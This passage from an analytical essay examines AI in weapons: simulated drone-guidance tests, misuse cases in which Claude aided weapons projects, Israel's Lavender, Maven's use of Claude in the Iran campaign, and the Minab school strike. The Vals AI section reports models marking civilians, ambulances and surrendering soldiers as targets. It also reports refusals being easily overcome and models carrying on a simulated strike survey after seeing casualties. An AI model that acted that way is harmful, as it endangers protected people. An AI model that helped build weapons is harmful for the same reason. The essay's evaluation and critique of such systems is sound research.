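In a second test, the software had to find a target with the drone's cameras and release a weight over it. Its only information about the target's location was that it was roughly ahead and within a certain distance. This is closer to what an autonomous weapon does, although there was only one target and nobody else nearby to confuse with it.

Anthropic counted a flight as a success if its typical drop landed within five metres of the target. Every model succeeded on at least 83% of flights when the target was a stationary bullseye. When the target moved at about three metres a second, a jogging pace, Mythos Preview succeeded on 77% of flights, Opus 5 on 76%, Mythos 5 on 69% and Kimi K3 on 53%, while Sonnet 5 usually missed. When the target weaved in gusting wind, only Opus 5 succeeded regularly, on 28% of flights.

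Kimi K3's 53% may matter more than the higher scores, because Anthropic can refuse requests to Claude and ban the people who make them, but the developer of an open-weight model like Kimi K3 can't do either for copies that run on other people's computers.

In the third test, the drone had to fly through a series of waypoints. With a reliable GPS signal, every model except Sonnet 5 wrote software that could fly the route, and the drone usually stopped within a metre or two of its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's drone typically ended up 15 to 20 metres away, the two Mythos models' drones just under 30, and the others more than 100. All the models did badly when the signal slowly drifted away from the true position, and none succeeded at the hardest setting. GPS interference, which is common in Ukraine, would therefore have defeated much of this software.

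Anthropic emphasises that these are only simulations and that anything meant to work on a battlefield must be tested on real hardware. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some things easier, but vehicles are also easier to camouflage in a simulation. Anthropic describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models had no internet access, no ready-made solutions and no engineer studying the flight data with them.

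That seems right about the help a model would get from people, but may not be right about the physical world. In NAVER's tests, the model that did best in simulation could not follow moving targets with real drones. Software that hits 47% of moving vehicles in a simulation might do better with a human partner and worse in real wind, and we can't tell from Anthropic's tests which effect is larger. A team with real drones could also lose one at every attempt, which doesn't happen in a simulation.

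### Drone-Bench: following a person through an office

Anthropic reports no scores for human engineers on its guidance tests, but Drone-Bench, the benchmark that grew out of Project Pilot, includes a human comparison. Andon Labs created the benchmark in consultation with Anthropic but ran the tests itself, without giving Anthropic access.

The benchmark has the same five sub-tasks as the original project, from mapping the office to following the person. The Andon Labs team, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote a baseline solution to each with the help of coding agents. A model attempts each sub-task in simulation and passes if its software does at least as well as the baseline.

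Anthropic and Andon Labs report results for 15 models from three developers, starting with GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached the baseline at least once in ten runs on four of the five sub-tasks, but on average on only three. It failed at building the map, where the best score was about 47% of the baseline.

Across models, average performance was about six months behind the best single runs. Consistency matters a lot because the five programs have to work together. If each program worked in 90% of runs, independently of the others, all five would work in only about 59%.

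Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried Fable 5's software on a real drone. The software detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline did. But errors in the map carried over into the programs for locating the drone and navigating, and the drone couldn't get from one room to another. In one flight, it flew at a wall that the software had identified as a doorway.

Only the map was missing, so Anthropic and Andon Labs expected complete success to come suddenly once a model could build one. By 21 September, a model had passed all five sub-tasks. Bloj (2026) reports in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* ("OpenAI's latest model can operate a drone to 'monitor' individuals") that GPT-6 Astra beat the AI-assisted human baseline on each.

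This is a real advance, but the task was fairly easy. The drones moved slowly through one office floor plan with a limited number of people, and nobody tested the software outdoors in a crowd. The baselines are also poor evidence of what a language model adds, because Andon Labs had coding agents to help write them. Drone-Bench compares a model working alone with people who also had a model, so it doesn't show how those people would have done without one.

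A separate benchmark with almost the same name tests more basic skills. Holder, an aerospace autonomy engineer, gave models four tasks: learning to control an unknown system, estimating a drone's position and speed from patchy sensor data, flying it from one point to another, and training a vision-language-action model to follow arrows in images. Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on all four. Over three months, the success rate of Claude models on these tasks rose from about 20% to 60%.

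Holder needed only an hour or two to solve most of the tasks by hand, and concluded in early 2026 that models probably couldn't yet design a complete drone controller from scratch. Holder thought they lacked coherence over long pieces of work more than any specific knowledge. Later results have made that conclusion out of date, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's September tests, the three best models wrote working guidance, navigation and control software for every type of task.

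### Weapons projects that used Claude

Some people have already tried to use language models for this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six weapons-related operations that the company shut down: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four used Claude to develop weapons or their software, and two used it for procurement or to gather intelligence.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

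One of the Russian groups, probably a small team of freelancers, tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without a human decision. It tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. The design included a small onboard language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The drone would have used one language model in development and another in flight, though narrow software could probably have chosen between those three actions.

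Two of the Chinese projects were less like the ones in Yemen and Russia. In one, Claude helped draft a specification and a proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes. In the other, it helped build software that ranks an opponent's air defences and other military sites as targets. The user changed that software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

Unlike a simulation, these cases show demand for such help. They are weaker evidence that the help made a difference, because Anthropic reports no attack in which anyone used this software. The users already had the weapons hardware their software was for, and experience with it. Claude seems mainly to have done software work for people who had most of the other things a weapons project needs.

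We also can't tell from these six cases how common such projects are. Anthropic can report only the projects it catches among its own users. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would never appear in a report like this.

Banning a user stops further help from the model, but the user keeps what it has already written. Before Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, the group had built a set of simulation tools that works without Claude. The Chinese group with the air-defence software also ran another model on its own network. Anthropic has since added classifiers meant to block such requests, which may matter most for projects still at an early stage.

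### The reporter's drone

In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Matt Smith, a freelance reporter and a beginner at building drones, describes asking four popular chatbots to help him build an autonomous attack drone, with chalk in place of the explosive. The chatbots gave him detailed advice despite their safeguards.

Building the drone took months. A kit never arrived, wiring diagrams were missing or wrong, and the chatbots were bad at guessing which of a dozen wires was misplaced. Smith eventually hired several people, including drone experts in Africa and South Asia and a local expert to interpret their advice.

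The software for recognising and tracking a target took one day, which fits Anthropic's view that materials and manufacturing will continue to limit what such groups can do.

But one day was only enough to get the software running on a small computer. In late July the drone flew a preset route by itself, hundreds of feet up, returned to within a few feet of its launch site, and hit the ground at high speed. It had followed its route on the map correctly but mishandled its altitude. The flight didn't involve following a target, so the targeting software was never tested in the air.

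The drone flew, then crashed because its instructions didn't match the physical machine. The crash therefore doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI makes software easy while hardware remains hard. An experienced drone engineer would probably have checked the altitude before the first autonomous flight. Smith didn't know to check, and the chatbots' advice didn't prevent the mistake.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists account describes one person's experience and can support opposite conclusions. Someone with no background in electronics got a large drone to fly a route autonomously, which they might not have managed without a chatbot. But they also had months to spare, money for parts and several paid advisers, and still failed.

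### How scarce is the expertise?

Holder doubts that language models have made much difference to who can build such a drone. The knowledge required is a few hundred lines of well-documented code, whereas a biological weapon might take years of laboratory practice. Holder says a "sufficiently motivated bad actor in 2022" could have built one, and is more worried about models that operate machines themselves.

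Anthropic argues that expertise in writing guidance software has been scarce and expensive, and that as models remove this constraint, more groups will be able to develop precise weapons adapted to their own needs.

Good evidence supports Holder's view. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* reports that two engineers used an object-detection model to make a drone find people and fly at them at full speed, and added facial recognition. The work took only a few hours. But they were engineers, and flying at whoever is in front of the camera is much easier than hitting a moving vehicle in wind. Holder's hour or two per task is also the speed of someone who does this for a living.

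Holder also gives a reason to think that some of the expertise is scarce. Models seemed weaker at drone control than at ordinary software, and Holder suggests this is because US export rules keep most drone-control code inside defence companies. If so, much of what makes a weapon accurate is not public, even though the basics of flying a drone are. Both authors could then be right, but about different software. A person in 2022 could have made a drone that flies towards people, while a drone that reliably hits moving vehicles would have needed an experienced team.

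A group might also buy the software ready-made instead of having an engineer or a language model write it. An army that can buy one of the cheap guidance modules already in use in Ukraine has little reason to ask a language model to write new guidance software.

Groups that can't buy such a module may still find working code that somebody has published or stolen. Code is easy to copy, so one skilled person can write it for everybody, which weakens the case that language models matter. However, someone still has to get the copied code to work on a different drone with different sensors. A language model could be most valuable there, but that is also where Smith's attempt went wrong.

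The size of the group also matters because the software's cost is spread over all its drones. Suppose it costs $500,000 for a team of engineers to write and test the software. For an army that builds 10,000 drones, that is $50 a drone, so replacing the engineers with a language model would save almost nothing per drone. For a group with 100 drones, it is $5,000 a drone, which might be more than the drone itself costs. By the substitution test, a language model adds little to what a large army can do and perhaps a lot to what a small armed group can do, if the group can get the drones.

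The time a language model saves also depends on how much of the project is software. Let *s* be the share of the project's time that software would take without the model, and suppose the model makes that part *k* times as fast. If nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its original time. When software is a fifth of the work, a model that doubles the speed of that part shortens the project by only 10%, and one that wrote the code instantly would shorten it by 20%. When software is four-fifths of the work, the savings are 40% and 80%. A group like the one in Yemen, which already has rockets, is probably closer to four-fifths, while a beginner who has to source and solder every part may be closer to a fifth.

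This formula assumes that people would eventually have finished the software without the model. For a beginner who would otherwise have given up, the model affects whether the project succeeds at all, which a calculation of hours saved can't measure. Anthropic and Holder disagree mainly about how many such beginners there are, and neither has counted them.

### What an uplift study would have to measure

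An uplift study tests how much better people do at a task with a language model than without one. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations don't measure uplift directly. They measure what models can do alone, and a very capable model could still add little for someone who could have downloaded the answer.

There is little evidence from human users. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airman explores whether novice coders can develop AI programs military applications* describes an airman who built a military application over three months with the help of three paid chatbots. The result is encouraging for beginners writing military software, but the application didn't guide a drone, and without a comparison group we can't tell how far the airman would have got with textbooks. Holder cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which AI made untrained employees about twice as fast at tasks with a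 robot dog. That is closer to the evidence we need, but a robot dog doesn't have to stay airborne, and both the models and the task have changed since then.

A better study would randomly assign people to work with or without a language model. Those without it should still have the internet, published code and ordinary commercial software, because a real group would have them too. Otherwise, the study would overstate the model's effect by including the value of those other resources. A third group could use a ready-made guidance module, to check whether people who can buy one gain anything more from a model.

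The participants should include beginners, software engineers with no drone experience, and people who build drones professionally. Holder's argument and Anthropic's lead to different predictions about the software engineers. If the knowledge is easy to find, they should do nearly as well without the model, though perhaps a little more slowly. If the knowledge is scarce, many of them should fail without the model but succeed with it.

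They would also have to fly real drones. The task could be harmless, such as following a marked cart around an empty field, because that requires much of the same perception, planning and control. Researchers would need to record how many people finished, how long they took, how much they spent, how many drones they crashed and how much help they needed from others. They should then test each finished drone on routes and in weather that its builder hadn't prepared for. A single good demonstration isn't enough, because Smith's drone would have counted as a success for most of its flight.

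Such a study would need about 240 people if, for example, 20% succeeded without a language model and 50% with one. Researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and there would be six groups if they tested people at three levels of experience, with and without a language model. Many participants would need several drones, and the cost may be one reason companies publish simulated evaluations instead.

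The result would also depend on which model people used. Researchers could test a company's model with its safeguards on to measure what an ordinary customer could get out of it. They could also test an open-weight model, which would show what people could still get if every company's safeguards worked perfectly. Based on Anthropic's figures, the open-weight test would have shown little benefit for hitting moving vehicles in September 2026, when Kimi K3 hit one about once in 60 launches. Researchers would have to repeat that test with each new generation of open models.

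## Choosing whom to strike: Lavender, Maven and tests of frontier models

Guidance software helps a weapon hit its target, but someone must still choose the target. In Gaza and Iran, militaries have used decision-support systems to propose thousands of people and places to attack. As intelligence officers described it in 2024, Israel's Lavender used narrow machine learning to score people. The US military's Maven Smart System now includes a language model.

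### Lavender: a score for almost everyone in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, relies on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics set those people apart, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

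Somebody has to pick a cut-off to turn the scores into a target list. Lowering the cut-off adds people against whom the evidence is weaker. According to +972, the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The program flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones, and their homes as possible targets for air strikes.

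The officers said the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. If that sample was typical of the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such affiliation. This estimate already accounts for how rare militants are, because the army checked only people Lavender had flagged. But more people than that may have been wrongly flagged, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so someone affiliated with it was not necessarily a fighter. The error rate would also probably have risen whenever the army lowered the cut-off. The people Lavender flagged by mistake reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name.

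Officers could adopt the lists without examining why Lavender had picked someone. One of them told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. At an hour per name, the same work would take more than 18 years. The 20-second check could catch only the mistake of flagging a woman, so it would miss a man flagged because he shared a militant's name.

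The Israeli army rejected this account, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software differently, since a database can also rank the people in it. But they contradict each other about the human review of targets. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as the AI Now Institute points out, nobody has published an evaluation of Lavender.

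Lavender was also only one part of the process. The Conversation describes two other programs that +972 reported on, Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list comes home, often to their family. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have protected those families, because the army chose to bomb people at home.

Fortune (2024) observed that most warnings about AI in war had been about "Terminator-style" weapons, whereas Lavender was a different kind of danger. Nothing in the officers' account involves a language model, so if they are right, an army does not need one to generate a list of tens of thousands of people to kill.

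### How Maven grew from an image detector into a planning platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first software labelled objects in the footage, such as vehicles and buildings, which is a narrow task.

Today's Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, does far more. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a single program that combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest and rank targets, and help work out the fuel and munitions for each strike. It also uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents. Boulanin recounts that Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon's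 cloud business to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies.

"Maven recommended it" can therefore mean that an image detector found an object, that a ranking program put an old database entry near the top of a list, or that a language model summarised a report. These programs use different information and fail in different ways.

| | Scoring program (Lavender, as reported) | Image detector (early Maven) | Language model (in today's Maven) |
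|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The same kinds of data about every person | Video or satellite images | Reports, messages and often images |
| Output | A number for each person | Labels on objects | Summaries, rankings or drafts in words |
| Needed in advance | Examples of known militants | Labelled pictures of each type of object | A written instruction |
| Typical mistake | Flags someone whose data resemble a militant's | Mislabels or misses an object | Leaves out a crucial fact or invents one |

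A language model's main advantage is that it can use information nobody has put into a database. Suppose an analyst writes in a report that a wall now separates a school from the base next door. A scoring program can't use that sentence until someone turns it into a data field, but a language model can use it as written. Anthropic tested models on locating people from fragments of information, and found that on some military and intelligence tasks they could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could.

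But a summary is harder to check than a score. If a model's summary omits the sentence about the wall, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Claude and the thousand targets

The US and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets had been struck with Maven's help after 24 hours, and 13,000 after a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every three minutes over the month.

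Accounts of Claude's role differ a good deal. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Albergotti mentions only scanning and summarising. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude had not drawn up lists of targets. The source had an obvious interest in playing down Claude's role.

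The figure of 1,000 seems to have changed meaning as people repeated it. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated *hundreds* of coordinates, which enabled the United States to *hit* more than 1,000 targets. That figure counts the targets hit, not the targets Claude suggested. Many of the sites had probably been on US lists for years, since Central Command keeps a target list that the military has compiled over decades.

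It is well established that Maven contained Claude and that the military relied on Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. It is not established whether Claude chose the targets or how much slower the campaign would have been without it. Much of the time saved may have come from putting all the data and planning tools in one program, which doesn't require a language model.

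### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

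The mistake was years old. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance for the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) was also told that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows the military did not take all feasible precautions.

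EconoTimes reports that people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff at Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

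No source shows that AI caused the strike or that Claude picked the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Officials told the newspaper that the strike resulted from human error. The best evidence that AI played a role comes from Bloomberg, which describes software that passed on a mistake people had made. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, and a full account may still change this assessment.

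Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI turned it into decisions faster and left less opportunity to verify it. This fits Bloomberg's report that Maven reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. But a slower campaign would have started from the same wrong label, and would have spared the school only if someone had used the extra time to look at recent images or ask the specialists.

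Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. Central Command seems to have reached a similar view. By September it had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

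### Vals AI's test on the same school

In November 2026 the US evaluation company Vals AI published tests that bear directly on whether AI would have spotted the school. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers three settings: satellite images of Minab, drone images of a battlefield, and a drone survey in which people die. Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

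In the satellite test, the models had to mark and prioritise targets in real images from 2024 and 2025. The Russian technology site SecurityLab reports in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* ("AI picks civilians for strikes", 2026) that a fence had by then separated the school from the military complex for several years, and that the more detailed images showed children in a playground. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%). An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 6%.

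Three OpenAI models never marked the school at first, but they may have been refusing the task rather than recognising the school. After the researchers easily overcame refusals, the same models marked it in 28% to 41% of trials.

These results are a reason for caution about using AI to check target lists. If Central Command had asked Opus 5.5 to check the pictures, the model would probably have confirmed the mistake. But the test had no equivalent of an internet search, which Albergotti thinks could also have prevented the strike. The test also used only one site. Its 32 trials are enough to show that Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.6 behave differently on these images, but they give little indication of how often either model would mark schools elsewhere.

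### Drone images and the simulated survey

For the drone images, Vals AI built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, villagers, journalists, ambulances and medics. It took pictures from almost 200 viewpoints, and the models had to mark the military targets in them.

Every model marked targets at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6%. About half of the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). No company's filters blocked any of the requests.

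Vals AI found that the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Opus 5.5 sometimes marked several of these in one image. The 71% figure counts any marked target, including tanks and armed soldiers, so it doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 marked these people and vehicles.

The survey tested whether models would stop after seeing the results of their reports. A model looked at images from an observation drone and reported whether a person was visible. Each time it reported one, a simulated strike followed, and the next image showed the bodies and the damage. Most models continued the task. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw images of the aftermath 20 times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote "that's fine, just report" in its reasoning after noting that the scene seemed to show casualties.

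Opus 5.5 had readily marked targets in single images, but it often stopped in these scenarios. In one scenario, it refused to continue in about 90% of runs, according to SecurityLab. But in one run it refused only after eight strikes, whose victims included children, people in press or aid workers' vests, and a surrendering soldier.

GPT-6 Astra's results showed the opposite pattern. It rarely marked a target when the task mentioned military targets, but it completed a survey that involved only reporting whether people were visible. A model that refuses one step of the kill chain may therefore perform another that looks harmless by itself.

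Vals AI says it did not evaluate the models' targeting accuracy, their compliance with the law of war, their effectiveness in a real weapon, or their performance in the US military's actual procedures. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. 24 Kanal points out in *Это доступно каждому* ("Anyone can do this", 2026) that the models were commercial ones, not the versions that companies supply to armed forces. The study is therefore good evidence that safeguards were weak in November 2026, but poor evidence of how many civilians a military system would put on a target list. Anthropic responded that the tested uses break its rules and that it was working on more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was updating its models' training to cover drones.

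The researchers think general models are still impractical for live targeting, because they respond too slowly and need too much computing power to run on a drone. They worry more that someone could have these models label huge amounts of battlefield video and use it to train a narrow targeting program. The finished weapon would then contain no language model, much like a drone whose guidance software a model wrote. People can label video too, and Ukraine has plenty of experience of this, so the model would mainly save labour. But if the model labelled ambulances as targets, the narrow program would learn to target them too.

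### Does telling fighters from civilians take general reasoning?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that machines could be more humane than soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that violated either.

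Such a program depends on identifying what is in front of the weapon. A rule against attacking people who surrender is useless if nothing on board can recognise a surrender. Scene understanding, as Boulanin describes it, would provide that ability. If six people run towards a damaged vehicle, a general model might indicate whether they are rescuing the wounded or recovering a machine gun.

Some parts of choosing whom to strike don't require general reasoning. The Belfer Center describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians entering an area or the symbols on humanitarian sites. A red cross on a white background is a simple shape, and a small detector can learn to recognize it just as it can learn to recognize a tank. Surrender is harder to recognize because it can take many forms, such as raising both hands, waving a shirt or lying still, and because a soldier who is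 lying still may instead be aiming a weapon.

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots' sensors and vision software were not good enough to tell civilians from fighters, and that programmers had no definition of a civilian they could put into code. The law defines a civilian mostly as someone who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to common sense, which robots don't have.

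Khlaaf makes a similar objection to language models, and argues that they fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and are unlikely to solve problems that differ from their training data. War constantly produces such problems, so Khlaaf doubts that these models can succeed in it and thinks using them could make attacks indiscriminate.

Sharkey's point about definitions is now much weaker. Nobody gave Opus 5.5 a written definition of "civilian", but it inferred during the survey that its reports were getting civilians killed. No tank detector could have done that, and Arkin could fairly count it as a machine declining to take part in unlawful killing. Lavender, by contrast, produces scores by matching patterns in phone data and can't take innocent explanations into account.

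But the same model also marked ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Since it could recognise a press vest, it could probably recognise an ambulance too. It probably recognised more in the picture than it used when asked for targets. A safer weapon would need a model that can tell who is protected and acts on this every time, and Vals AI's tests give no reason to expect that consistency.

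Khlaaf's figure of 50% is too sweeping, because accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task, but the worry behind it is better founded. Opus 5.5 marked the school about eleven times as often as the older Opus 4.6, so reliability doesn't simply improve with each new model. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the school more often or just refused more, but either way a buyer couldn't have assumed that the newer model was safer.

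More context can also make a model more likely to mistake civilians for soldiers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* quotes Ukrainian soldiers who say that Russian troops dress as civilians and move in civilian cars. Given such reports, a model, like a human pilot, might reasonably classify a car near the front as carrying soldiers when it is carrying a family.

Nobody seems to have tested a narrow detector, a general model and trained soldiers on the same images, with the correct answer for each person known in advance, and counted how many protected people each would attack. Such a test would settle much of this. It is plausible that distinguishing protected people from lawful targets in a crowded town takes general reasoning, but there is no good evidence yet that adding a language model to a weapon would reduce civilian deaths.

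### What speed does to a person's approval

Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons under most definitions, because a person approves the target and other people launch the strike. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to either program, even though both could propose thousands of wrong targets. Some definitions are broader. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, include battlefield planning platforms among the AI weapons they want to regulate.

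Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial. In practice, the only difference is often one person, who is likely to trust whatever the software proposes. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Khlaaf replies that they can't be reliable enough for decision support either. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) agree that company "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons set a very low bar.

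Khlaaf's conclusion holds only if human approval catches few of the software's errors. A doctor can safely use a test that is wrong one time in ten if they do a second test before operating. In the same way, an army can use unreliable software if the people who approve its proposals examine independent evidence. The 20-second check that Abraham describes did not involve such evidence, and neither did the review of the Minab site, where people relied on the same outdated records as the software.

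Software that produces targets faster makes it harder to check each one properly. The average time available per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have nearly two and a half hours for each of 100 targets, but only about 14 minutes for each of 1,000. The 86 seconds between strikes on Iran isn't the time spent on each review, because many people worked in parallel and some began a day or two ahead.

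The number of wrong strikes can then grow much faster than the number of proposed targets. If software proposes *N* targets, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the army attacks *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong. With 1,000 proposals and careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, the army attacks 10 wrong targets. With 10,000 proposals and hurried reviewers who catch only 20%, it attacks 400, which is 40 times as many, even though the software is just as accurate.

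Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti about this risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, better software alone won't help much, because commanders will spend the time it saves on more targets. They could instead spend it on checking, as Central Command says it has begun to do.

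A language model can fill the target queue faster and write a persuasive legal justification for every target, which would make a tired officer more likely to approve. It could also search for reasons *not* to strike, such as an old note about a new wall. This second use is safer, because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time. But reviewers may come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the strike is justified, and the satellite test suggests that Opus 5.5 would often have raised no alarm.

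Commanders usually have more choice about speed than they admit. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. Some decisions about people on a target list or mobile launchers can't wait long either, because the person may leave the house or the launcher may drive away. But buildings don't move, and the military complex in Minab had been there for years. Spending another day checking which of its buildings were still in military use would have set the campaign back very little.

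## Which large-scale harms would need general reasoning

The strikes on the school in Minab and the gas station in Zaporizhzhia were single attacks, but many people who want strict control of autonomous weapons fear much larger harms, such as swarms that kill thousands, a war that nobody decided to start, a coup that needs no soldiers, or an AI system that turns weapons on its operators. Narrow software could already perform most of the tasks in a mass attack, but an AI system could hardly plot against its operators without general reasoning.

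### Mass attack by many cheap drones

*Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released in November 2017, shows tiny drones that recognise a person's face, fly up to their head and set off an explosive charge. In the film, terrorists get hold of the drones and kill people around the world.

The film's warning is mainly about scale. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls a weapon scalable if having many more of it is enough to increase its impact. Ten thousand rifles need people to fire them, and 10,000 hand-flown drones need about as many pilots. If each drone can find and hit a person by itself, the number of attackers no longer limits the number of victims.

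Such a drone has to recognise people, fly to them and avoid obstacles. Narrow software can do all of this, as the two engineers showed when they made a drone chase people. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a forum post, points out that massacring civilians requires much less precise targeting and less autonomy than destroying military targets on a battlefield. A detector that can't tell a soldier from a child is enough for indiscriminate killing, though it is of little use to an army that wants to obey the law.

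Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill so many people and couldn't reliably spare civilians. He and Russell discussed this possibility in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Drones in a true swarm share information and coordinate their movements, which would help them overwhelm a defended base but matters less against an undefended crowd.

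Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre noted that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the film's drones. But he agreed that the basic technology exists, and that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

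According to *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell and three co-authors replied in 2018 that countries may have an incentive to build large drone armies, that defending against drones is hard, and that terrorists could get enough of them for a coordinated attack. The 2018 blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* quotes their warning that an arms race would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to unrestrained groups.

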